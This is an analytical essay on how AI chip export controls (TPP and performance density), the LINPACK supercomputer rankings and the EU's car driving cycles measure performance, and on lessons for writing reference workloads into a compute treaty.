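The main APP limit had to rise too. Wassenaar members agreed to raise it in December 2009, and by November 2023 it stood at 70 WT, 93 times the original limit. On average, it had doubled about every 2.7 years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 64-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 2.05 to 3.79 years, so the limit roughly kept pace with the hardware.

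APP is nearly useless for rating AI chips, which mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Officials removed short operations from the score in 2006 because those operations inflated it, but by 2022 these were the operations they most needed to count. In 2025, by Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures, AMD's top chip was only 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's in 16-bit arithmetic but 63 times as fast in 64-bit arithmetic. The 64-bit gap was so large because Nvidia had given most of the chip area for 64-bit arithmetic to other work.

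### Why officials preferred a theoretical score

People had suggested alternatives to CTP since 1999, from counting processors to formulas that included memory bandwidth or the speed of the links between processors. BIS objected that all of these were hard to define or required even more confidential data from makers. It chose APP partly because exporters could calculate it easily from existing industry standards.

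BIS did not explain why it rejected a benchmark as the legal measure, but its objections to other formulas apply even more strongly to benchmarks. Officials would have to specify the program, the problem size and the permitted tuning. An exporter must also know before a sale whether it needs a licence, and peak performance can be calculated from the design without a test. A seller could also lower a benchmark score by using poor software, but would have to change the hardware to lower peak performance.

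Officials used benchmarks to choose the weights. They compared vector and other computers on a range of applications and on LINPACK, a test that solves a large system of equations, and called the resulting weight of 0.3 a rough approximation. APP is therefore a theoretical score calibrated by tests. This makes it somewhat more realistic with little extra work, but the weights suit only the machines and programs that officials studied.

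The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also favored simplicity in its AI chip rules. It received 43 public comments on its first rule, some of them complaining that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation". BIS considered writing a guide to the calculation but decided to simplify the calculation instead, as it describes in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

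### The 2022 limits, the A800 and the H800

The first rule took effect in October 2022. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the agency gives its aim as restricting China's access to advanced computing for military modernization, including nuclear weapons, and for surveillance. A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions at once: a score of at least 4,800, and a total data rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips. BIS later named the score total processing performance (TPP):

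TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak rate in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each multiply-accumulate is a multiplication followed by an addition, so it counts as two operations. Speed gained from sparsity doesn't count, and a chip that supports several number formats gets its highest score among them.

For the H100 with 16-bit numbers, MacTOPS is about 494.75, so TPP = 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. The chip does twice as many 8-bit operations, but each counts half as much, so the score is the same. This weighting corrects the fault in CTP that gave chips higher scores for splitting their arithmetic units. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra still scores 1.5 times as high with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, because its 4-bit peak is six times its 16-bit peak.

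Nvidia's leading chip before the H100, the A100, scored 4,992 and had links of 600 gigabytes per second, so it barely exceeded both limits. Since a chip had to meet both conditions, Nvidia could avoid the licence requirement by slowing only the links. It did so with the A800 and H800:

| Chip | TPP | Links to other GPUs (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | 80 |
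| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | 80 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3.35 | 80 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3.35 | 80 |

The H800's connection to its server adds 128 gigabytes per second, bringing its total bandwidth to 528 gigabytes per second, still below the limit. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia also cut the H800's 64-bit arithmetic speed. TPP can't be the reason, since the H100's 64-bit peak of 67 trillion operations per second gives a score of only 4,288. Separate controls on supercomputers may explain the cut.

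The slower links reduce performance much less than they reduce bandwidth. If a training job on H100s spends 10% of its time waiting for these links, the wait on H800s is 2.25 times as long, and the whole job takes 12.5% longer. Engineers can reduce the loss by overlapping communication with arithmetic or by adapting the model, as DeepSeek did with V3. A year after the first rule, BIS concluded that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

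### Performance density and the H20

In October 2023, BIS dropped the condition on links, so that a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. The A800 and H800 both exceeded it. (In reply to one comment BIS wrote that it was keeping the data-rate condition, but the new thresholds don't include it, and the law firm Baker McKenzie and the National Law Review both describe it as removed.)

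BIS also wanted to stop buyers from combining many small chips that each stayed under the limit. It therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's die in square millimetres. The limits for data-centre chips combine the two measures:

| TPP | Density at which controls apply |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
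| below 1,600 | none |

An exporter of chips that scored below 4,800 and had a density under 5.92 could notify BIS and wait 25 days for a possible objection instead of applying for a licence.

If Nvidia had split the H100's design into four separate chips, each would score about 3,960, which is under 4,800, but the density would still be 19.4, so the controls would apply. Nvidia would have to split the design into ten chips to get each score below 1,600.

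A maker can also lower the density by using a larger die, but chip factories can't print a single die much larger than 800 square millimetres. A chip scoring just under 4,800 would need a die area of 3,000 square millimetres to stay below a density of 1.6. One scoring just under 2,400 would need only 750 square millimetres to stay below 3.2, which is less than the H100's 814.

Nvidia used that die for the H20. It left out 41% of the H100's cores, by Wccftech's account, and the remaining cores do matrix arithmetic only about a quarter as fast. The result is a TPP of 2,368, or 1.3% below the limit, and a density 9% below the limit. Del Sozzo and colleagues name the H20, L20 and L2 as the top Nvidia chips exportable under these limits. Published peak rates and die areas show which limit each one avoids:

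| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | How it avoids the controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H800 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | it doesn't |
| A100 and A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | it doesn't |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | TPP under 2,400 and density under 3.2 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | density under 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 | TPP under 1,600 |

Nvidia also modified a gaming chip to meet the export rules. BIS exempted chips that scored below 4,800 if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. The RTX 4090 scored about 5,285, so Nvidia made a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, that scores about 4,700.

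After the rules dropped the condition on links, Nvidia gave the H20 the full 900 gigabytes per second of link bandwidth, which it had reduced on the H800. No rule limited the memory on a finished accelerator, and Nvidia gave the H20 more and faster memory than the original H100.

### When the work moved towards memory

BIS wrote the 2023 limits mainly to control chips for training. Under these limits, the H20 has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic throughput, a severe restriction for training limited by arithmetic. However, it is still slightly faster than the H100 at decode with few simultaneous requests.

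That advantage became more important after the H20 went on sale. OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, and these models and the reinforcement learning used to train them shifted much of the work to decode. This made the H20 more useful for frontier AI work, although its TPP stayed at 2,368.

In December 2024, US officials first restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the memory mounted beside an AI processor. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the controls apply to memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its package. They exempt memory already packaged with a processor. Chinese chipmakers could no longer buy recent HBM for their own accelerators, but Chinese cloud companies could still buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes of it.

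In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that the requirement covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory or link bandwidth. Officials thus added memory bandwidth to the controls through an instruction to one company, about a year after the H20 went on sale. That summer they agreed to let sales resume.

### What the rules measure in late 2026

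In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China for a 25% fee, as the law firm Pillsbury recounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) followed in January. In November, the agency added a limit for whole data centres. The main quantities that the rules now measure are:

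| Quantity | Limit | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| TPP and density of a chip | the October 2023 limits | whether controls apply |
| TPP of a chip | 21,000 | whether BIS considers a licence for China case by case or presumes refusal |
| DRAM bandwidth of a chip | 6,500 GB/s | the same |
| Bandwidth of HBM per mm² | 2 GB/s | whether controls apply to memory sold separately |
| Combined TPP in a data centre | 12,000,000 | whether remote use by Chinese companies requires a licence |

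This time officials fitted the limits to existing chips. BIS now limits DRAM bandwidth, which includes HBM, as well as TPP. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, well within both limits for case-by-case review. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the MI325X a TPP of 20,800, only 1% below the limit, and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second.

Two other conditions make the H20 strategy hard to repeat under this policy. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. For each product, the total TPP an exporter ships to China also can't exceed half the total it has shipped to US customers. A chip made only for China has no US sales, so its quota would be zero. These conditions block such designs more reliably than a better formula would, because officials don't have to predict which part of a chip will matter next.

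BIS also requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment. The laboratory confirms that TPP, DRAM bandwidth, link bandwidth and memory capacity don't exceed the figures in the application. It doesn't have to run an AI model.

The limit on DRAM bandwidth still leaves gaps. It doesn't cover SRAM, the small, fast memory inside a processor, which Nvidia's Groq 3 relies on for decode. It also doesn't cover DRAM that a chip reaches over its links if the exporter counts that traffic as link bandwidth, which the January policy doesn't limit. The requirement for prior US sales keeps chipmakers from exploiting these gaps with a new design for China, but a state that copied only the numerical limits would lack that protection.

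The November limit on data centres uses TPP alone. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to the computing that one data centre, or several linked ones, provides to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Twelve million TPP equals about 758 H100s or H200s, or about 214 of Nvidia's newer B300s, which score about 56,000 each.

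*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) states that the agency wants to restrict both the training and the running of advanced models. TPP is a poor measure of the capacity to run them. At the limit, a data centre with H200s has about 3,600 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, while one with B300s, at 8 terabytes per second each, has about 1,700. An operator that mainly serves reasoning models to Chinese customers could therefore gain capacity and stay under the limit by choosing the older H200. The public can comment on the rule until January 2027.

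### Did the metric fail?

Nvidia complied with the law as written by designing the A800, H800 and H20 to fall below the published limits, and BIS had to change the controls to restrict them. According to BIS, the 2022 limits failed even to control training. The 2023 limits controlled training much better but did not control inference. In each case, sales continued for about a year or more before the government tightened the controls.

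The best defence of TPP is that limits based on it still substantially cut the performance of the chips China could buy. Anyone with a datasheet can calculate TPP, and officials could enforce the limits without access to Chinese data centres. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare the B300 with the best Nvidia chip that China could buy under each policy. The next table adds the corresponding ratios for memory bandwidth.

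| Policy | Best chip for China | B300's advantage in TPP | B300's advantage in memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 limits | H800 | 3.54 times | 2.4 times |
| October 2023 limits | H20 | 23.6 times | 2.0 times |
| Sales of the H200 by licence | H200 | 3.54 times | 1.7 times |

A gap of 23.6 times is large, even though part of it comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which much AI work can't use. With 16-bit numbers, the gap would be about 16 times. The controls also raised the price of arithmetic, since the B300 offers 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20. But the gap in memory bandwidth shrank after the stricter 2023 limits, because Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H800.

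The 3.54 appears twice because the H800 and H200 have the same arithmetic performance as the H100. Commentary on the H200 decision also shows how people can treat an official metric as a measure of overall performance. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, a forum post, calls the H200 six times more powerful than the H20. The H200 has about six times the H20's arithmetic performance but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth.

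These ratios compare single chips rather than countries. Del Sozzo and colleagues assume that the controls work and that no seller beyond the controls' reach offers a comparable chip. They consider the H200 only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, although they cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025. Software can also narrow the gap. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) urges the US government to track how Chinese laboratories get more out of uncontrolled chips, since TPP can't reflect those gains.

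A limit on the memory bandwidth listed in the datasheet would have caught the H20 in 2023 without a benchmark. A benchmark suite would have caught it only if it included inference, because pretraining tests underrate the H20 much as TPP does.

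## Keep the test or replace it: LINPACK and the official car driving cycle

When the work a test represents changes, the test's owners can keep it so that results from different years stay comparable, or replace it so that results match current use. The organizers of the TOP500 supercomputer ranking have kept the LINPACK test since 1993. The European Union replaced the driving cycle behind its official fuel figures in 2017. The new cycle is the closest precedent for a reference workload under an international agreement, because states agreed on it through the United Nations.

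### How LINPACK works and why it survived

Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee, introduced LINPACK. The computer has to solve n equations with n unknowns, written Ax = b, where A is a table of n × n random numbers. The system is dense, which means that almost every unknown appears in every equation. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* prescribes a standard method, LU factorization with partial pivoting. The computer splits A into two triangular tables, reordering the equations along the way to avoid dividing by very small numbers, and then works out the unknowns one after another. This takes about 2/3 × n³ operations on 64-bit numbers, so

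score = (2/3 × n³) / time

Operators choose n themselves and may optimize the software for their machine. LineShine, the Chinese computer that now leads the ranking, solved a system with n = 37,647,359 (Dongarra, 2026, *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*). The table A fills about 11.3 of the machine's roughly 13 petabytes of memory, and the solution takes about four and a half hours at the measured speed. The computer does some 25 million operations for each number in the table, and a good program reuses each number many times after fetching it from memory. Arithmetic speed therefore limits the result far more than memory bandwidth does.

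TOP500 defends the test mainly on practical grounds. Any supercomputer can run it, whatever its design, which matters because the organizers have to compile 500 results twice a year. The same task has worked for machines whose speeds span 12 orders of magnitude, so TOP500 can follow trends over decades. A single score also encourages competition between manufacturers and countries. Unlike the US export-control agency, TOP500 rejects peak performance as a measure, because some new machines have been too unstable to finish a LINPACK run.

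The organizers let some parts of the test change. Dongarra and Heroux (2013) recall in *Toward a New Metric for Ranking High Performance Computing Systems* that LINPACK began with 100 equations, moved to 1,000 and then dropped any limit on size. Programmers also changed the software drastically to suit new kinds of machines. TOP500 has kept the type of problem, the 64-bit arithmetic and the way of counting operations. It bans multiplication methods that need fewer operations, and methods that find a rough answer in low precision and then refine it.

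TOP500 (2026) also disqualifies machines built mainly to rank high, and asks a random sample of sites to confirm their entries. To stop manufacturers from filling the list with their own machines, it limits systems at a manufacturer's own sites to 5% of its total installed performance.

### How far LINPACK has drifted from real work

Dongarra and Heroux write that in the early 1990s LINPACK ranked computers much as full scientific programs did. By 2013 the match had become poor. The many scientific programs that simulate fluids, structures or the weather do little arithmetic on each number they fetch, and they read from scattered places in memory. On Titan, the top-ranked machine of November 2012, graphics processors did all the arithmetic for the LINPACK result, while real programs typically ran on the ordinary processors when they were first moved to the machine. Dongarra and Heroux warn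 that designing a computer for a good LINPACK score could lead to the wrong choices for real work.

AI has added a second kind of drift, because it uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Dongarra and Luszczek point out in *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (2025) that 64-bit performance fell when Nvidia moved from its Hopper chips to the newer Blackwell ones. A new chip that is much faster for AI can therefore be slower on LINPACK, which uses 64-bit arithmetic.

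Software may fill part of that gap. *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura, 2026) builds 64-bit multiplication out of 8-bit floating-point operations. TOP500 explicitly bans emulation that uses integers. Its rules don't mention 8-bit floating-point numbers, but they require 64-bit operations, which presumably rules them out too. The ban keeps old and new scores comparable, but if scientists adopt emulation, LINPACK will underrate the machines they use.

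LineShine's rating depends heavily on the number format. The machine has 45,360 LX2 processors. Dongarra gives each a peak of 60.3 trillion operations per second with 64-bit numbers and 241.2 trillion with 16-bit ones, and a memory bandwidth of about 4 terabytes per second. The H100's 64-bit peak is 67 trillion, so LineShine equals about 40,800 H100s by that measure. It equals about 11,100 by 16-bit peak and about 54,200 by memory bandwidth. A treaty that used the best-known computer ranking would overstate LineShine's capacity for AI training almost fourfold.

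### Companion tests instead of a replacement

Dongarra and Heroux designed a second test, High Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG), to rank the same machines differently from LINPACK. They did not propose to abolish LINPACK, which they valued because it has a historical record and the public understands it.

HPCG also solves equations, but each equation contains only a few of the unknowns, as in a simulation where each point interacts only with its neighbours. The computer starts from a guess and improves it step by step. It does two operations for each number it fetches from the table. The number takes up eight bytes and its position typically another four, so the computer does about one operation for every six bytes it fetches. LineShine's fast memory can deliver about 181 petabytes per second, so by this estimate the machine can reach at most about 30 petaflops on HPCG (a petaflop is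 a quadrillion operations per second). It scored 22 petaflops, while its 64-bit arithmetic units could do over 2,700.

A third test, HPL-MxP, solves dense linear equations like LINPACK's but allows low-precision arithmetic. The computer factorizes the matrix using low-precision numbers, such as 16-bit ones, and then refines the rough answer until it is as accurate as LINPACK requires. The score is LINPACK's operation count divided by the total time, including the refinement.

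Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives LineShine's LINPACK and HPCG results on the November 2026 list, which are unchanged from June. The HPL-MxP results and the other machines' scores below come from the June announcement, TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). An exaflop is 1,000 petaflops.

| Machine | LINPACK (exaflops) | HPCG (petaflops) | HPL-MxP (exaflops) |
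|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | 2.198 | 22.00 | 7.92 |
| El Capitan, United States | 1.809 | 17.41 | 16.7 |
| Frontier, United States | 1.353 | 14.05 | 11.4 |
| Aurora, United States | 1.012 | 5.61 | 11.6 |

LineShine is 1.2 times as fast as El Capitan on LINPACK and 1.3 times as fast on HPCG, but less than half as fast on HPL-MxP. LineShine has no separate accelerators for low-precision arithmetic. Japan's Fugaku ranks ninth on LINPACK, with 0.442 exaflops, but third on HPCG, with 16.00 petaflops. Aurora is 2.3 times as fast as Fugaku on LINPACK, but Fugaku is 2.9 times as fast on HPCG.

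No single factor converts LINPACK scores into scores on the companion tests. HPL-MxP scores range from 3.6 times the LINPACK score for LineShine to 24.4 times for SoftBank's CHIE-4. A regulator who used one machine's ratio to estimate the other's HPL-MxP score would be wrong by a factor of almost seven.

HPL-MxP also needed correcting. *HPL MxP*, an online critique, explains that the low-precision phase takes nearly all the time in large runs, so halving the number of bits roughly doubles the score. Entries using 8-bit arithmetic began to appear around November 2025 and distorted the ranking. The rules now require at least 16 bits. The check on the final answer did not prevent the problem because the test generates unusually easy equations, for which a computer can correct even a very rough first answer with little computation.

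Companion tests only help if people run them and look at the results. Sandia LabNews' *Benchmark developed by Mike Heroux gains adherents* reports that HPCG entries grew from 15 to more than 60 in the benchmark's first 18 months, still a small share of 500 machines. JUPITER Booster, a German system that ranks fifth on LINPACK, had no HPCG result in June 2026. The main TOP500 ranking still depends on LINPACK alone, and TOP500 complains that politicians treat a machine's rank as valid for all kinds of work.

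### China's withdrawal and return

The TOP500 is voluntary, and China stopped entering its best machines. In 2022, a Chinese scientist told the South China Morning Post (*No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*) that the country's supercomputing institutions had "indefinitely halted" the supply of data because of trade frictions with the United States. Researchers had published papers about two new machines, Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3, but nobody had submitted LINPACK results for either.

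Sources disagree about when China began withdrawing from the list. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* gives about 2021, while a Reuters report in The Standard, *China beats US with worlds fastest supercomputer* (2026), gives 2023. Both may be right if China first withheld its fastest machines and later stopped submitting new ones. China still had 173 systems on the list in mid-2022, more than any other country, but by November 2026 it had 18, compared with 163 for the United States.

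Dongarra's explanation is that Beijing feared tougher American measures if it advertised its progress, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Asia Financial. The United States had blacklisted five Chinese supercomputing organizations in 2019. Data Center Dynamics reports that China's own 2024 ranking also left out its known exaflop machines and put the country's fastest computer at 488 petaflops.

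LineShine's entry in June 2026 was therefore a surprise. Tom's Hardware suggests that disclosure had become less risky, because the machine uses only Chinese technology and its builders reportedly needed no public money. The builders still don't name the maker of the processor. China chose to reveal a machine that does best on 64-bit work, and we can infer little from the result about the AI capacity China may have elsewhere.

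Most large American cloud companies don't enter their AI machines in TOP500 either. Research by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, cited in The Standard, found that xAI's Colossus was probably already more powerful than El Capitan. The fixed test has given TOP500 a consistent scale for more than 30 years, but the list omits many of the machines that a compute treaty would need to count.

### The old driving cycle and its growing gap

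A driving cycle is a table that gives a car's speed for every second of a test. The car stands on rollers in a laboratory, a driver follows the prescribed speeds, and instruments measure the exhaust. These measurements determine the car's official fuel consumption and carbon dioxide (CO2) figures. European carmakers pay fines if the average CO2 figure of the cars they sell exceeds a limit, so they want low figures.

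The New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) combined a slow urban part from 1970 with a faster part that regulators added around 1990. Its designers drew the speed curve with straight lines instead of recording real drivers. The car covered 11 kilometres in just under 20 minutes, stood still for about a quarter of that time, and took 26 seconds to reach 50 kilometres per hour.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, compared official fuel-use figures for cars with everyday fuel use in a series of reports that includes *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019). The average gap rose from 9% in 2001 to 42% in 2016, according to Wheels Within Wales, citing the 2017 edition. It then steadied at 39% in 2017, according to CLEPA's *ICCT – From laboratory to road*, which summarizes the next edition. That edition covered about 1.3 million cars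 in eight countries.

Official emissions fell 30% between 2001 and 2017, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. Adding each year's gap between official and on-road emissions gives about 185 and 165 grams, a drop of only about 11%, so well over half of the official improvement did not occur in real driving.

Some gap between official and real-world fuel use is inevitable. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, a review of the evidence, confirms that driving style, traffic and the car's equipment all strongly affect fuel use. If the gap were the same for every car in every year, the official figures would still rank cars correctly and show progress accurately. But the gap has become more than four times as large, and drivers and traffic are unlikely to have changed enough to explain that.

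Carmakers had learned to use the test's loose rules, and much of what they did was legal. Before the laboratory test, they let the car roll to a stop on a track to find out how much resistance the rollers should apply. They could lower that resistance by using special tyres at high pressure, taping over the gaps between body panels, and pushing the brake pads back from the discs. In the laboratory, they could start with a full battery, so the engine did not have to charge it, and choose a warm room, which reduces friction. The rules then let them declare a CO2 value 4% below the measured one.

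Engineers also developed technology that suited the cycle. A start-stop system, which switches the engine off when the car stands still, saves more fuel in a test with long stops than on a motorway. It also helps drivers in city traffic, so it falls between general and test-specific optimization. Volkswagen's diesel software, which American authorities exposed in 2015, was clearly test detection, but it concerned nitrogen oxides and explains little of the gap in fuel use.

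### A new cycle from recorded driving

The replacement is the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). Like the AI benchmarks that replay coding sessions, it came from recordings of real use. Researchers collected about 765,000 kilometres of driving from Europe, the United States, Japan, South Korea and India, and turned them into a cycle in four main steps:

1. They sorted the data by speed into low, medium, high and extra-high ranges.
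2. They gave each region a weight that reflected its volume of traffic.
3. They cut the recordings into short trips, each running from one stop to the next, and into periods of standing still.
4. They searched for a combination of these pieces whose mix of speeds and accelerations closely matched that of the weighted data.

For ordinary cars, the resulting cycle lasts 30 minutes, covers 23 kilometres and reaches 131 kilometres per hour. The car stands still for only 13% of the time. The new procedure also has stricter rules on tyres, temperature and battery charge, and accounts for the weight of optional equipment.

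Some disagreements about what was representative remained after the recordings. Japan leaves out the extra-high-speed part, which suits European motorways better than Japanese roads. China, whose drivers were not among those recorded, later developed its own cycle and uses it to rate the range of electric cars. The United States contributed data but kept its existing tests.

States negotiated the procedure in the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in Geneva. They adopted it twice, because the forum administers two agreements with different members and voting rules:

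| | Global Technical Regulation No. 15 | UN Regulation No. 154 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1998 | 1958 |
| Adopted | March 2014 | June 2020, in force January 2021 |
| Members include | EU, Japan, United States, China, India | EU, Japan, Britain, but not the United States, China or India |
| Rule for adoption | consensus of the parties present and voting | four-fifths of the votes cast |
| What a party must do | a party that votes in favour must start its national process for considering the rules, but need not adopt them | a party that applies the regulation must accept approvals that other such parties grant under it |

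Under the 1998 agreement, a single objection blocks a regulation. Under the 1958 agreement, the EU may cast the votes of its member states, which numbered 27 in 2020. Those votes alone could block any proposal, but seven opponents could also stop one that only the EU supported, because 27 of 34 votes is 79%, just short of the required four-fifths. An approved regulation still fails if more than a fifth of all parties object within six months. A party can also decline to apply a regulation that the others have adopted.

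These rules let states with different interests share one procedure. Regulation No. 154 contains separate versions for Europe and Japan, along with a stricter one that combines their requirements. The drawback is that a shared text doesn't guarantee identical tests.

Planning began in 2007, so the states took more than six years to agree on the global text and over 13 to bring Regulation No. 154 into force. The EU acted between those dates, requiring the new test for new types of car from September 2017 and for all new cars a year later, as CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) notes. Ordinary driving changes slowly enough for a negotiation of this length, but AI workloads change too fast for one.

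### Changing the test under a binding limit

The EU had already set a limit of 95 grams of CO2 per kilometre for the average new car, on the old test's scale. The new test gives higher values for the same car, so keeping the same number would have made the limit much stricter. Lawmakers had promised comparable strictness, so they needed results on both scales.

Because testing every car twice would have been expensive, the European Commission's research centre wrote CO2MPAS, a computer model that estimates the old result from the new test. A laboratory ran the car on the new cycle and recorded data such as engine speed, temperature and battery current. CO2MPAS adjusted a simulated car until it reproduced those measurements, then ran it through the old cycle. If the carmaker's own figure for the old test was no more than 4% below the model's, the authorities accepted it. Otherwise the carmaker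 could run the old test in a laboratory. The authorities also ordered real tests for a random sample.

Until the end of 2020, the Commission judged carmakers by their values on the old scale. It then calculated each company's new limit from its 2020 averages:

new limit = old limit × (average on the new test / average on the old test)

This formula adjusts for differences between companies' cars, but it also rewards companies for declaring high values on the new test. Suppose a company's cars average 95 grams on the old test and its old limit is also 95. If they average 115 on the new test, its new limit is 115. If the company declares 120, its limit becomes 120, and once it declares accurate values, its cars can average up to 5 grams above the limit it should have had and still comply. The 4% tolerance gave companies another way to raise their limits, because a lower average on the old test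 also increases the ratio.

Carmakers had spent years lowering their test results, but now they had a reason to raise them. In July 2018, the Commission reported signs that some were doing this. The new-test values they declared were on average 4.5% higher than their measured values, and in some cases 13% higher. The Commission also found cars tested with start-stop switched off or with a depleted battery, which the engine then had to recharge. These settings would raise the new-test value and leave the modelled old one largely unchanged.

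High declared values don't prove manipulation. A cautious company may leave a margin in case later checks find cars that emit more than it declared. Higher values also mean higher taxes in the many countries that tax cars by their official CO2. But caution can't explain why a company would switch off a fuel-saving system for the test.

The EU planned to cut the average limit to 15% below a 2021 baseline in 2025 and 37.5% below it in 2030, so an inflated baseline would have loosened the rules for a decade. In the example, the 2025 limit would have been 102 grams instead of 98. Lawmakers responded by tightening the test conditions and basing the 2025 and 2030 limits on measured values instead of declared ones. The limits for 2021 to 2024 still depended on declared values.

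Parties to a compute treaty would face the same temptation if they used each state's own results to convert its cap from an old test to a new one. A state that made its chips look faster on the new test would get a higher cap. The EU's remedy would be harder to apply to chips, because the quality of the software can change the measured value itself.

### The gap since the change

The ICCT expected the new test to cut the gap roughly in half, but its Europe director, Peter Mock, warned that new loopholes could widen it again. CleanTechnica quotes him calling for road tests and a legal limit on the gap.

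The EU required new cars from 2021 to have meters that measure their fuel use, and it made manufacturers report the data, as the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *New analysis shows real-world fuel economy ‘gap’ stabilising* describes. Earlier estimates had relied on sources such as drivers' fuel logs and company fleets, which may not represent typical drivers.

In March 2024 the Commission published the first results, for cars registered in 2021. Petrol and diesel cars used about 20% more fuel than their official figures. This was roughly half the 2017 gap and close to the ICCT's forecast.

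The gap may be growing again. The ICCT's analysis of German drivers' fuel logs found that it rose from about 8% for cars registered in 2018 to about 14% for those registered in 2022. Part of this rise may come from the end of carmakers' incentive to inflate their declared values. If they declared unusually high values before 2021, the early gap looked smaller than it really was.

Plug-in hybrids, which can run on either a battery or a fuel engine, did far worse, with real emissions about 3.5 times the official figures. The main cause was the weighting of the battery and engine results, which assumed that owners drove much more of the distance on electricity than they did. If a car emits 160 grams per kilometre on its engine and none on its battery, its official figure is 40 grams when the assumed electric share is 75%, but it emits 120 grams when the real share is 25%. Regulators could correct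 such an error without designing a new cycle, and the EU has begun to lower the assumed electric share.

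## Writing reference workloads into a compute treaty

States have tied binding limits for cars to a reference test, but they have not done this for AI chips. No treaty limiting AI computing is in force, and the draft treaties and laws that set limits define them by the number of arithmetic operations. This section's discussion of reference workloads in a treaty is therefore analysis and proposal.

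### What existing texts measure

One detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organization. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops the development of AI far smarter than humans, though they concede that the political will doesn't exist yet. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². For further training of existing models, the ban starts at 10²³.

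To enforce these limits, each state would have to keep every group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared, monitored facility. Three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building would exceed that threshold. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to do 10²² operations and two years to do 10²⁴, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak performance.

The draft defines an H100-equivalent as 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second or a total processing performance (TPP, the score used in American export controls) of 15,840. The two definitions agree for the H100 but not for newer chips. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of about 56,000, or 3.5 H100-equivalents, because its 4-bit arithmetic is especially fast, but by 16-bit performance it equals only about 2.4. Scher and colleagues add up TPP to measure clusters, so the higher figure presumably applies, but they don't specify which number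 format to use for a chip that supports several.

The unit also ignores memory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that memory matters in AI training but consider it less important than operations per second. Under their definition, a state could keep 107 H20s in an unmonitored building, since the chips' combined TPP is just below the limit. Those chips would have as much memory bandwidth as 128 H100s and more than 10 terabytes of memory. The cluster would be weak for pretraining but strong for decode with few simultaneous requests. The draft mainly targets training, so its designers might accept this gap. But the cluster could also generate the attempts used in reinforcement learning, which the draft counts as training.

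The United States and China would control any changes. They are the only initial members of the draft's Executive Council, which decides by consensus. A technical body may propose new definitions, presumably including that of the chip unit, and either state can veto them. In an emergency, the head of that body can immediately change the training thresholds or the size of cluster that needs monitoring, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The emergency powers don't explicitly cover the formula for converting chips. The Council must hold a review conference every three years. Other parties can take part, but only the Council adopts amendments.

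The European Union's AI Act, which is already law, counts the operations used to train each model, so it doesn't need to rate chips. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer then has extra duties. The European Commission must amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. It does this through a delegated act, which it adopts itself but which the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block.

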